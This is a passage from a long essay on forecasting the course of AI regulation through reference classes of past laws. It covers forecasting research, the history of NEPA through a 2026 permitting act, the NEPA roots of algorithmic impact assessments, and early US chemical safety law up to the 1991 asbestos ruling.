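# How Well Past Regulation Predicts the Course of AI Regulation

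## How past laws are used to forecast AI regulation

Laws written specifically for artificial intelligence are only a few years old, so there is little record of how they usually turn out. Companies, campaigners and officials who want to predict their course look at older laws in other fields, and they often cite two. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, began as a short clause requiring federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects and grew into a long procedure. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018, and governments on other continents have copied parts of it. Either law can be used to argue that AI rules will develop the same way. Such an argument is a forecast, even if it includes no date or probability.

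Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) is a clear example of forecasting AI regulation from a past law. The essay, posted that April on the Effective Altruism Forum, addresses people who want governments to regulate AI because it might cause a catastrophe. Tabarrok argues that governments care little about anything beyond the next election or their own borders, compete militarily, and favour small, well-organised groups. In Tabarrok's view, the most AI safety campaigners can reasonably hope for is the success of the 1970s environmental movement. That movement won the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which binds the federal government itself and served no interest the government already had. Yet Tabarrok writes that NEPA is now a barrier to cutting carbon emissions, because oil and gas projects and highways have exemptions while solar farms, wind farms and high-speed rail do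 not. "AI safety advocates should not expect to do much better than this," Tabarrok concludes, especially since many of their proposals would have governments issue permits for AI models as NEPA does for construction.

A commenter called tlevin replied that this showed, at most, that governments will regulate AI badly by default, not that campaigning for particular rules does harm. Tabarrok answered that environmentalists had won the specific powers they asked for in NEPA, but other interests later used those powers for their own ends. In response, tlevin argued that Tabarrok needed to show that failures like NEPA are more relevant to AI than other laws are, or more numerous than the successes. The successes tlevin named were the Clean Air Act, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting, and the bans on leaded petrol and on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer.

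Other readers objected on different grounds. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, commented on the LessWrong copy of Tabarrok's essay that campaigners know how often regulation misfires but want it anyway, because they expect a world without it to go worse. His point concerns whether to campaign for a law, which the record of past laws cannot settle alone. What happens to a law after it passes is a narrower question, and tlevin's challenge suggests approaching it by counting how past laws turned out.

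### Reference-class forecasting

Reference-class forecasting means predicting how a case will turn out from the recorded outcomes of similar past cases, before looking at the case's own details. The set of past cases is the reference class, and the share of them that had a given outcome is the base rate.

The idea goes back to *Intuitive Prediction*, a report that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote for the US defence research agency in 1977. It separated two kinds of information. Someone predicting the sales of a new novel knows things about its author and plot, and may also know how novels in general sell. People rely on what they know about the particular case, even when that is little, and neglect the general record even when they have it. One result is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. A building goes up on time only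 if no delivery comes late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but if ten independent mishaps each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 65%. Planners who consider the mishaps one by one tend to miss this. They can instead ask how long such buildings usually take, which doesn't require listing the mishaps.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an example of this from Kahneman's own work. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert in curriculum development, then tried to recall how long similar teams had taken. About 40% had given up, and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The expert also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years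 later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, turned the idea into a working tool for construction budgets. A railway shows how it goes.

1. Choose the class. It has to be large enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, so for a new railway the forecaster takes past railways.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes. In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects overran their forecast costs by 44.7% on average, after removing inflation. The forecaster also needs the spread around that average.
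3. Place the new case in the distribution. With no special reason to think this railway better or worse than the others, a budget of 100 million becomes an expected cost of about 145 million.
4. Adjust for what is particular to the case, but only as far as such particulars have predicted outcomes before.

The fourth step is where most of the discipline lies. Kahneman and Tversky held that the forecast should fall between the average of the class and the forecaster's own impression of the case, and closer to the average the less predictable the matter is. As a formula:

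forecast = base rate + r × (impression − base rate)

The value of r measures how well impressions have predicted outcomes, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose, as a made-up example, that legislatures repealed 20% of comparable laws within ten years, and that a forecaster who has read everything about a new law feels that its repeal is 60% likely. If r is 0.25, the forecast is 30%. It moves only a quarter of the way from the 20% rate towards the forecaster's impression, which is uncomfortable for anyone who has spent months studying the law.

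In the summer of 2004, the UK's transport department and Treasury adopted the method for large transport projects. Hardly anyone had used it before then. Flyvbjerg and his co-workers had reviewed several hundred cost and demand forecasts and found none that used a reference class.

### One law, many classes

Joseph Matveyenko, one of two forecasters interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, recalls a mentor's advice to start with the base rate as the first forecast and update from there. He adds that finding the base rate is often the hardest step. Much of the difficulty comes from the reference-class problem, which is that any case belongs to many classes with different base rates.

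Kahneman and Tversky illustrated the problem of choosing a comparison class with the example of a book. A publisher could compare a new title with the same author's other books, with books on the same topic, or with hardcover novels in general. The widest class gives the most reliable statistics but groups books that have little in common. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but there are few of them, and the new one's sales may well fall outside their range. Kahneman and Tversky leaned towards books on the same topic, but this was a judgement for which they offered no formula. In *The outside view*, the blogger Collins quotes later instructions in which Kahneman and Dan Lovallo concede that finding the right class "involves both art and science".

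Choosing the right reference class is only a mild problem in construction. A railway bridge can be classed with railways, which have an average cost overrun of 44.7% in Flyvbjerg's data, or with bridges and tunnels, which average 33.8%. Roads also overrun, by an average of 20.4%, so a planner who picks the wrong class will still raise the budget.

The choice of which past laws to compare an AI law with can reverse the forecast. Among the cases Tabarrok and tlevin raised, NEPA alone gives one failure in one case. Adding tlevin's four successes makes the failure rate one in five, and adding nuclear power, which Tabarrok also cites as regulation gone wrong, makes it two in six. None of these figures can be trusted, because each writer chose cases to make a point, and the distortion from choosing cases unfairly (a selection effect) can be as large as the thing being measured. A less partisan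 forecaster would still have to decide which group of laws an AI law belongs to. A state law that makes companies study the risks of their AI systems is a duty to write assessments, like NEPA, but it is also a rule about a new technology, a state consumer protection law, and a law that a rich industry opposes. NEPA orders agencies to study effects and does not itself grant or refuse permits, so it is a weaker match for a licensing scheme for AI models than Tabarrok suggests.

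Kahneman and Tversky suggested that when cases look too different to compare, forecasters should change the quantity they predict. The development costs of two unrelated products have little to do with each other, but the percentages by which they overran their budgets can be compared, because realism in planning affects both. Similarly, a chemicals statute and an AI statute have little content in common, but forecasters can compare whether their duties took effect on the planned date and whether they were still in force ten years later.

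### The experimental record

*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) reports the best direct test of forecasting from precedents. Green and Armstrong sent experts short, disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam, with three to six possible endings for each. Some experts just chose an ending. Others had to list similar past conflicts, rate the similarity of each from 0 to 10, and say which ending it suggested. Under a fixed rule, the forecast was the ending suggested by the most similar conflict.

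Random guesses would have been right 28% of the time. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, and experts using the structured procedure 46%. The gain varied by conflict. Analogy forecasts were right 92% of the time about the dam but only 8% about the takeover, and unaided experts did better on the nurses' dispute. The sample of eight conflicts was also small, and Green and Armstrong did not assign the experts to methods at random.

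For anyone arguing from NEPA, the more useful result is that experts who could think of only one precedent were right 38% of the time, not much better than those who used no method. Those who thought of two or more were right 56% of the time. People who can recall several precedents may simply be better informed, though experts with more years of experience in conflict management were no more accurate. Experts also did badly when their personal forecast contradicted the precedents they had listed. In these 22 cases, they were right 25% of the time, while the mechanical rule would have been right 45% of the time.

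Green and Armstrong also give a regulatory example of the risk of relying on a single precedent. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials compared the site only with the port of Milford Haven in Wales, which they considered the most similar. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to count as safe. In February 1996 a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. A law can similarly be too new to serve as a precedent.

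Larger numbers come from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers put probabilities on 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test a certain missile by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania, won. In *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credit the win to training, teamwork, prediction markets, putting the best forecasters together in elite teams, and better ways of combining forecasts.

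The project's training bears on precedents because its first rule was to look for comparison classes, also called reference classes. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which the project randomly assigned forecasters to a course of under an hour or to no course. Trained forecasters beat untrained ones in all four years, by between 6% and 12% on the Brier score, a measure of error, which is a small but solid gain for such a short course.

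It is much less certain how much of the gain comes from comparison classes. In the first year, a rival course taught people to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, but not to use comparison classes. It did just as well, with an 11% gain against 10% for the course that taught them. In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to tick which rules they had used. Forecasts made using comparison classes had an average error of 0.17, the lowest for any rule, against 0.49 among untrained forecasters. But these results can reflect the situation as much as the skill. Forecasters may use comparison classes on questions where a good class is easy to find, and those may be the easy questions. The rule about reviewing one's past mistakes had the highest average error, 1.04, which Chang and colleagues explain by saying that people conduct such reviews after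 a forecast has gone wrong.

Only one of these experiments involved government policy. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts about two programmes in an EU country: a subsidy of up to €400 for students' laptops and a course in internet safety for parents. The experts forecast five quantities, such as the share of eligible parents who would complete the training. Twenty unaided experts were off by 95% on average. Another twenty, who first recalled similar programmes, were off by 87% and did worse than the unaided group on two of the five questions. They recalled about one precedent each and were free to depart from it, so their poor results fit what Green and Armstrong had found.

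Five more experts met over dinner, pooled their precedents and debated until they agreed. Their average error was 43%, less than half that of the unaided group. But Nikolopoulos and colleagues ran only one such session, and all five participants were highly expert, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the discussion. The forecasts were also about the take-up of programmes the government was certain to run. None of these experiments tested whether precedents can predict whether a law will survive.

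### Why budgets are easier than laws

The method has its best record in construction, which suits it unusually well. A cost overrun is a single number that can be calculated once a project is finished, and Flyvbjerg had 70 years of cost data. The errors also run in one direction, toward underestimating costs. Flyvbjerg argues that if bad data or crude models were the cause, overruns and underruns would roughly cancel out, and forecasts would have improved as the models did. Neither happened, so he blames optimism and deliberate understatement by promoters who want their projects approved. When a forecaster knows the direction of the errors, even a rough base rate removes a good part of them.

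People who forecast laws have no known bias of this kind to correct for. An industry that opposes a new duty warns that it will grow without limit, while the duty's supporters worry that the next legislature will gut it, and both have reasons to exaggerate. The past cases are few, and they are not independent, because legislators copy each other's statutes and read the history of earlier ones. For example, a legislature that has seen NEPA's requirements grow can write deadlines and page limits into its own law from the start.

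Laws also have persistent opponents. *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a notice from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, attributes experts' poor record in forecasting conflicts to the way the parties act and react many times and change as they do so. This describes a contested statute fairly well, since companies lobby against it, courts interpret it, agencies lose staff, and a new majority amends it. Unlike a railway, which has a final cost once it opens, a law has no end point, so any assessment of how it turned out depends on the year in which it is made.

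Flyvbjerg acknowledges that a suitable reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the method can miss outcomes without precedent. AI may well produce some of these outcomes. That possibility justifies leaving some probability for surprises, but it doesn't justify ignoring the record, as the curriculum team did after hearing how earlier teams had fared.

### Outcomes, dates and scores

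A base rate for laws needs a common unit, as construction has in the percentage overrun. One type of duty turns up in environmental law, chemicals law, data protection and AI law alike, and so allows comparison across them. An assessment duty is a legal duty to study and document the likely effects or risks of a project, product or system, usually before anyone uses it. Its trajectory is its path over time, from proposal through enactment, enforcement and amendment. At any given date an assessment duty has met one of five outcomes:

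- **Tightened:** after enactment the duty became broader, stricter or better enforced.
- **Held:** it stayed in force in roughly its original form.
- **Stalled:** the legislature never enacted it, or someone with the power to do so postponed its start.
- **Hollowed out:** it stayed on the books, but lawmakers narrowed it, the people it binds ignored it, or the authorities did not enforce it.
- **Rolled back:** lawmakers repealed it or replaced it with a weaker duty, or a court struck it down.

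These categories describe what happened to the duty, not whether it did any good. Tabarrok complains that the NEPA duty did harm after it tightened, and tlevin could accept that history and still dispute what it implies for AI. Sorting duties into the categories also takes judgement. If a legislature trims a duty slightly, two careful people could disagree about whether it held or was hollowed out.

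A usable forecast includes one of these outcomes, a date and a probability. "AI rules will go the way of NEPA" has none of the three, so no later event could show it to be wrong. A forecast with all three can be graded with the Brier score. Each possible outcome is assigned a value of 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the probabilities the forecaster gave. In this version, which Chang and colleagues used, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score.

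In a hypothetical example, a state law will require companies to assess their AI hiring tools from January 2028, and Ann and Ben forecast the status of this duty at the end of that year. Ann considers only NEPA and gives an 80% chance that the duty will have been tightened. Ben considers a wider set of laws and spreads his probability across the possible outcomes. In autumn 2027, the legislature postpones the start to 2030, so the duty has stalled.

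| Outcome | Ann's forecast | Ben's forecast | What happened | Ann's squared error | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.6400 | 0.01 |
| Held | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Stalled | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.9025 | 0.49 |
| Hollowed out | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| Rolled back | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| **Brier score** | | | | **1.55** | **0.64** |

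Someone who knew nothing and gave each outcome 20% would have scored 0.80. Ben did slightly better than that, and Ann did far worse. If the legislature had broadened the duty instead, Ann would have scored 0.05 and Ben 1.04. We can't tell from one law which of them is the better forecaster, and for the same reason Chang and colleagues counted only people who had answered more than 30 questions in a year.

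## US environmental review under NEPA, 1970 to 2026

Tabarrok's warning that AI rules could turn out like NEPA is based on the law as it stood in 2024. By then, judges and officials had reshaped the Act several times over 54 years. Congress has since cut it back substantially. Anyone forecasting from NEPA has to choose which period to use.

President Richard Nixon signed NEPA on 1 January 1970. Its central clause requires a federal agency proposing a major action "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment" to write "a detailed statement". The statement must cover the likely effects, the harms the agency can't avoid, the alternatives, the trade-off between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources the project would permanently use up. This document became known as the environmental impact statement. The Act also created the Council on Environmental Quality,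 a small White House office, to see that agencies complied. The clause doesn't forbid harmful projects, so an agency may proceed with one once it has properly described the harm.

### How the clause grew

Congress did not say how detailed a "detailed statement" had to be, or who could sue an agency over a poor one. Opponents of federal projects sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law from 1946 that lets people harmed by an agency's decision challenge it in court. In 2025, the Supreme Court raised the possibility that Congress never intended judges to review impact statements at all, as the law firm Perkins Coie notes in *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

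The first major ruling came in 1971. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power plants, had told its hearing boards that they could ignore environmental questions nobody had raised. In *Calvert Cliffs*, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that the Commission had to consider environmental questions "to the fullest extent possible", whether or not anyone raised them. According to *The Price of Speed* (Xuereb, 2026), a history of NEPA in the Environmental Law Reporter, the decision was part of a wider trend. Lower courts feared that industries had captured the agencies that regulated them, and they demanded fuller disclosure of evidence and reasons from agencies of all kinds.

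Agencies responded by writing longer documents, because leaving out a topic could lose them a lawsuit and adding an unnecessary chapter took only more time and paper. Nicholas Yost, who led the drafting of the Council's later rules, recalled that "proverbial kitchen sinks were thrown in to resist anticipated litigation". Busy officials didn't read the documents, which also put off the public they were meant to inform.

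President Jimmy Carter tried to reverse this in 1977 by ordering the Council to replace its advisory guidelines with binding rules, saying he did not want statements "measured by the inch or weighed by the pound". The 1978 rules set a normal length of 150 pages or less, let applicants ask for time limits, and made agencies publish a record of each decision. In 1979 the Supreme Court told judges to respect the rules. According to Xuereb, both the US Chamber of Commerce and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, praised them.

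The page limit failed to keep reviews short. WTOP's *House backs bill to speed permitting reviews* (2025) cites a recent study in which reviews often ran to nearly 600 pages. The most likely reason is that the Council had changed the recommended length but not how courts treated statements with gaps.

### The Supreme Court's limits

While lower courts were expanding agencies' duties under NEPA, the Supreme Court kept ruling for the agencies. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups wanted a single environmental impact statement on the combined effect of coal leases across the Northern Great Plains. The Court held that an agency owes a statement on an actual proposal, not on development that might follow, and it left the technical judgements to the agency. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), it unanimously rebuked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., for imposing procedures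 on nuclear regulators that no statute required. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in a national forest in Washington State, the Court said that an agency must discuss ways to reduce a project's harm but need not adopt any of them, because NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

Yost counted roughly 15 significant NEPA cases in the Supreme Court after the 1978 rules, and the Court read the law narrowly in all of them, but the procedure still grew. The Court took a NEPA case every few years, while opponents of projects now file about 115 suits a year in the lower courts. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a Cato Supreme Court Review article by two attorneys at the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, describes a long divergence between the Supreme Court and the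 lower courts. For decades, someone who followed only the Supreme Court's decisions would have wrongly expected NEPA to remain a modest paperwork duty.

### How many statements, how long, how often in court

Most federal actions do not require a full environmental impact statement. Xuereb takes the main figures from John Ruple and Kayla Race, who reviewed 1,499 federal court cases in 2020 and estimated that agencies make about 51,000 NEPA decisions a year. Roughly 95% are categorical exclusions, meaning the agency has already classed that kind of action as too minor to need a study. About 5% get an environmental assessment, a shorter document used to decide whether the effects are significant enough for a full statement. Around 1% get the full statement, or 513 documents a year, including 239 final versions that opponents can challenge.

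Agencies filed many more environmental impact statements in the early 1970s, well over a thousand a year by the Council on Environmental Quality's own counts. The number has fallen partly because agencies avoid having to write them. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson's 2023 study of lawsuits over large projects, which Xuereb quotes, found that agencies try to design projects to stay below the threshold of "significant" impact.

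As NEPA aged, agencies wrote fewer full environmental impact statements, but those they did write took far longer than intended. In 1981 the Council on Environmental Quality advised agencies that even a large, complex energy project should need only about 12 months for the whole process. The average in recent data is 4.5 years.

Ruple and Race found that opponents challenge only one NEPA decision in about 450, and that the government loses about 18% of the cases, counting plans that agencies withdrew by choice as losses. Critics of the law reply that about 30% of projects with a full environmental impact statement end up in court. The two rates are compatible, since 30% of 239 final statements is about 72 projects a year, which fits within a total of 115 lawsuits. They differ because the first includes tens of thousands of minor actions that nobody would bother to challenge, while the second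 covers only the largest projects. The rate of litigation therefore depends on the reference class, even within a single statute. Whether opponents would contest an AI developer's risk assessment would likewise depend on whether it resembled a routine exclusion from review or an impact statement for a new pipeline.

### The cuts of 2023 to 2025

Congress barely changed the core of NEPA for half a century. In 2020 the first Trump administration rewrote the Council's rules to speed up reviews, and the Biden administration later reversed much of that. In June 2023 Biden signed the Fiscal Responsibility Act, a debt-limit deal that also made the largest changes to NEPA since 1970. The act gave agencies two years to complete an environmental impact statement and limited its length to 150 pages, or 300 for an unusually complex one. It also limited the review requirement to actions under "substantial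 Federal control and responsibility", whereas earlier rules had covered actions potentially under such control.

On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14154, which revoked Carter's 1977 order and told the Council to propose withdrawing its rules. The Council withdrew them that spring, and each agency now writes its own procedures.

The Supreme Court followed on 29 May with *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah, after writing a statement of more than 3,600 pages. The Washington appeals court cancelled the approval because the statement did not fully analyse the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* records that all eight justices who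 took part voted to reverse, though three gave separate reasons. Writing for the other five, Justice Brett Kavanaugh said that agencies need not study projects "separate in time or place" from their own, and that judges must defer to them on how much detail is enough. He wrote that a "1970 legislative acorn" had grown into a "judicial oak" that hindered building. Xuereb sees little new law in the decision but finds novelty in its language, which echoes the "abundance" movement, a campaign to remove legal barriers to housing, transport and clean energy.

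The same movement had already won over Democrats in California, whose own Environmental Quality Act also dates from 1970. In June 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom celebrated two new laws that exempt housing built within existing urban areas from review under that Act. California moved in the same direction as the federal government, but its experience isn't independent evidence, because the same arguments and some of the same campaigners influenced both.

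In July 2025 Congress let project sponsors buy a faster federal review by paying 125% of its expected cost. That December the House passed the SPEED Act, a broader bill to limit reviews and lawsuits, by 221 votes to 196, but it stalled in the Senate. A forecaster writing in the summer of 2026 could reasonably have expected the cuts to environmental review to pause.

### The Act of December 2026

On 30 September 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). It passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December, and Trump signed it two days later. CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026) reports that 46 House Democrats voted for it and 165 against, and that their leaders said it "guts the National Environmental Policy Act".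 Geman's *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (2026) lists major business groups, many unions, and both the fossil fuel and renewable energy industries among its supporters. AI data centres are driving up demand for electricity, which added to the pressure for the bill.

The duty to write a statement remains. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), the text that senators negotiated before the vote, describes NEPA as a procedure that produces an "informational document" and mandates no particular outcome. Most of the changes affect how often the duty applies and what happens when an agency carries it out badly.

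The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) summarizes a bill that, as introduced, would require environmental studies for fewer projects. The bill would add exclusions from the definition of a major federal action, let agencies combine categorical exclusions, and let them accept an equivalent state or tribal review in place of their own. Agencies that miss deadlines would face penalties, including a ban on the agency head traveling more than 25 miles from the office on official business until the review is out.

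The new rules for lawsuits go further. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) compares them with the old ones:

| | Before | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue | Up to six years | 150 days |
| Who may sue | Anyone claiming injury from the decision | Only people who face direct harm and raised the issue in the public comment period |
| If the review is flawed | A court could cancel the approval or halt construction | The agency corrects the review while the project goes ahead |

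Joule Post calls the shorter filing period the sharpest change. David Bookbinder (2026), an environmental lawyer who opposed the bill, treats it as minor in a memo, because opponents who have followed a review can easily decide whether to sue within 150 days and usually want to sue quickly. His main objection is to the last row of the table. He argues that if no flaw in a statement can stop a project, an agency has every reason to do as little work as possible. Sankar (2026) makes the same argument in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, written for Earthjustice, a group that brings environmental lawsuits.

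Bookbinder is probably right about which change matters most. Fear of losing a project in court made the statements long, and BAAJA removes most of that fear. The memo also acknowledges that judges had already grown reluctant to cancel approvals, because agencies usually reach the same decision after redoing the paperwork. If fear of lawsuits is what kept the statements long, they should become noticeably shorter than their current length of about 600 pages over the next few years.

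Under the terms used for assessment duties, Congress has "hollowed out" NEPA. This label is provisional because agencies have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures and judges have not yet interpreted the new text.

### Obstacle or safeguard

People who see NEPA as an obstacle to building have good evidence of delay. A July 2025 study by the research institute Resources for the Future, which Joule Post summarises, covered solar and wind projects that went through a full environmental impact statement. Opponents sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects. The challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 for the rest. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster building, examined 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but the litigation delayed those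 projects by 3.9 years on average.

The 15-month gap probably overstates the delay lawsuits cause, because people tend to sue over large or badly sited projects that would have been slow anyway. Court statistics also leave out the money spent to avoid being sued. The planners of Boston's "Big Dig", which put a city motorway underground, signed more than 1,500 agreements to reduce its harms, partly to avoid lawsuits. Bennon and Wilson attribute half of the project's cost to these agreements. That cost rose from a forecast of $2.6 billion to nearly $15 billion. Supporters of BAAJA hoped to remove this kind of burden. The Institute for Progress's *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) called the bill the most ambitious attempt to streamline infrastructure permits in modern American history.

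Xuereb argues the opposite, that NEPA is a safeguard whose benefits are hard to count. She begins with an oil platform that blew out off Santa Barbara, California, in January 1969, before the Act was passed. The federal government had allowed the operator, Union Oil, to line the well with 239 feet of protective steel casing instead of the required 300, and had issued the construction permits without a public hearing. More than three million gallons of oil escaped. Residents had objected to drilling for years but had no legal way to make officials answer them. NEPA gave people in their position a way to do so. In Los Angeles, a settlement over the Century Freeway produced 1,175 homes for displaced residents. Even the Big Dig agreements had benefits, including 300 acres of green space.

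The Santa Barbara spill shows why people wanted the law, but not that the law works, since an agency could have disclosed the thin casing in a statement and approved the well anyway. The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 is harder for either side to use as evidence. The Interior Department had given BP's well a categorical exclusion, so nobody wrote a detailed study of that well before it blew out and killed 11 workers. A defender of NEPA can blame the exclusion, while a critic can reply that forty years of procedure had not led officials to look closely at the project that most needed it.

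Climate campaigners split along these lines in 2026. C2ES Action (2026), the advocacy partner of a climate think tank, backed BAAJA because its modelling showed more clean energy and lower emissions from power plants. Many large environmental groups lobbied against the bill, and seventeen state attorneys general raised legal objections.

### The lesson in 1975, 1995, 2020 and 2026

Four hypothetical careful forecasters each know NEPA's record only up to their own year and use it to predict what will happen to a new assessment duty.

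| Year | Record so far | Natural lesson | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Lower courts enforce the clause strictly, and agencies file well over a thousand statements a year | A short duty tightens fast | The Supreme Court sides with agencies in 1976 and 1978, and the number of statements falls |
| 1995 | The 1978 rules are still in force, and the Supreme Court has refused to add to the duty | After early growth, the duty holds | Reviews keep getting slower without any change to the clause |
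| 2020 | Full statements average 4.5 years, and Congress has made no major change in 50 years | The duty only grows, and legislators can't cut it | Congress amends it in 2023, 2025 and 2026 |
| 2026 | Congress, the president and the Supreme Court have all cut the duty back | A burdensome duty ends up hollowed out | Unknown |

All four lessons have their facts right, but the first three were a poor basis for predicting what would happen to NEPA next, and there is no better reason to treat the fourth as final. The 2020 lesson is the one that critics of AI regulation usually draw. It was the least reliable of the three that can be checked, because Congress made its first large amendment to NEPA within three years.

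One partial remedy is to compare laws at the same age. Most people who forecast AI rules want to know about the next five or ten years, so the relevant part of NEPA's history is the 1970s. In that decade, *Calvert Cliffs* and then binding national rules tightened the duty, while the Supreme Court set an upper limit on it. The 600-page statements and the backlash in Congress came when the law was several decades old. NEPA gives little reason to expect an AI assessment duty to become a comparable burden by 2030, or to count on a legislature to trim it if it does, since Congress took 53 years to make its first major cut to NEPA.

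Comparing AI regulation with NEPA at the same age still means relying on a single case. The 1970s were also an unusual decade, when judges distrusted agencies and the environmental movement was at its strongest. A legal duty that begins under less sympathetic judges could lose most of its force in its first decade without ever expanding.

### The model for algorithmic impact assessments

NEPA bears directly on AI law because the people who first proposed assessment duties for algorithms copied the idea from it. In *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution* (2015), the law professor Michael Froomkin suggested that anyone planning to collect data on people in public places should first publish a notice of the effects on privacy, modelled on NEPA's environmental impact statement. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst applied the idea to predictive policing software in *Disparate Impact in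 Big Data Policing* (2017). Before buying such software, a police department would publish an "algorithmic impact statement" comparing the available options, including how well each worked and whether it was likely to discriminate.

The AI Now Institute, a research group then at New York University, turned this into a general scheme for public bodies in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018). An agency would disclose the automated systems it used, assess them, let outside researchers examine them, and invite public comment. People could also challenge an agency that did this badly. The scheme also drew on privacy and human rights assessments, but its sequence of disclosure, study, comment and challenge closely follows NEPA's.

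These proposals fit government agencies better than companies. A federal agency considering a railway has a specific proposal, a decision date and a duty to explain itself in public, while a company may change its software every week and treat the details as trade secrets. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Selbst warned that companies asked to assess their own products would tend to turn the assessments into routine compliance. He still thought assessments were worth requiring, because they would make developers consider harms earlier and give regulators information for writing better rules later.

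*Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report by Emanuel Moss and colleagues for the research institute Data & Society, compared impact assessments across several fields and stressed that someone outside the organisation must be able to judge the assessment and demand changes. Judges had that role under NEPA. An AI law that requires companies to write assessments but lets no outsider see or contest them would copy NEPA's assessment requirement without the lawsuits that expanded it, so NEPA's history in the 1970s would be a poor guide to that law's future.

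## Chemical safety law in the United States and Europe

Lawsuits turned NEPA's short clause into a long procedure, whereas a single lawsuit left a detailed American chemical statute almost unused for 25 years after 1991. Much of the difference arose because opponents of a dam or a railway had to argue that an agency had studied too little, while chemical companies had to argue that an agency had not proved enough.

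### The Act of 1976

Congress started debating a general law on chemicals in 1971. *Toxic Substances*, a history by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Alumni Association, describes a long stalemate in which industry and environmental groups both opposed the bill. Congress ended the stalemate with compromises in 1976, as members were about to leave for an election. The resulting Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) gave the EPA power to collect information, order tests and restrict any chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk".

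The Act treated new and old chemicals differently. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days in advance. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the agency began its reviews, and they stayed on sale without any testing. The EPA could order tests on one of them, but usually only after showing that it might be dangerous, which is hard to do without test results. *Chemical Regulation*, a 2013 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, names this as a main reason the EPA knew so little about chemicals in use. By 2005 the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000.

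TSCA therefore made the regulator responsible for assessing chemicals, even though companies held most of the information and could wait until the regulator asked for it.

### The asbestos case

Asbestos should have been easy to regulate, because scientists had established that its fibres cause lung cancer and understood the danger better than that of almost any other industrial material. The EPA began work in 1979 on a rule to phase out most asbestos products over about seven years, and issued it in 1989. Manufacturers challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

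The Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) cancelled most of the rule. TSCA listed seven kinds of control, from a complete ban down to a notice warning buyers, and told the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" one that gave adequate protection. The court turned those words into a procedure:

1. The agency must show by "substantial evidence" that the risk is unreasonable, which means weighing the harm against what it would cost to prevent it.
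2. It must then take the mildest control, estimate the costs and benefits, and explain why that control is inadequate before it considers the next one.
3. It may ban a product only after working through every milder option, and it must answer any credible evidence that the substitutes are dangerous too.

The EPA had compared the ban only with having no new rule, and had skipped the options in between. Under the court's procedure, a second attempt covering seven controls and, say, twenty products would have required 140 separate estimates of costs and benefits, and a manufacturer could have challenged any of them.

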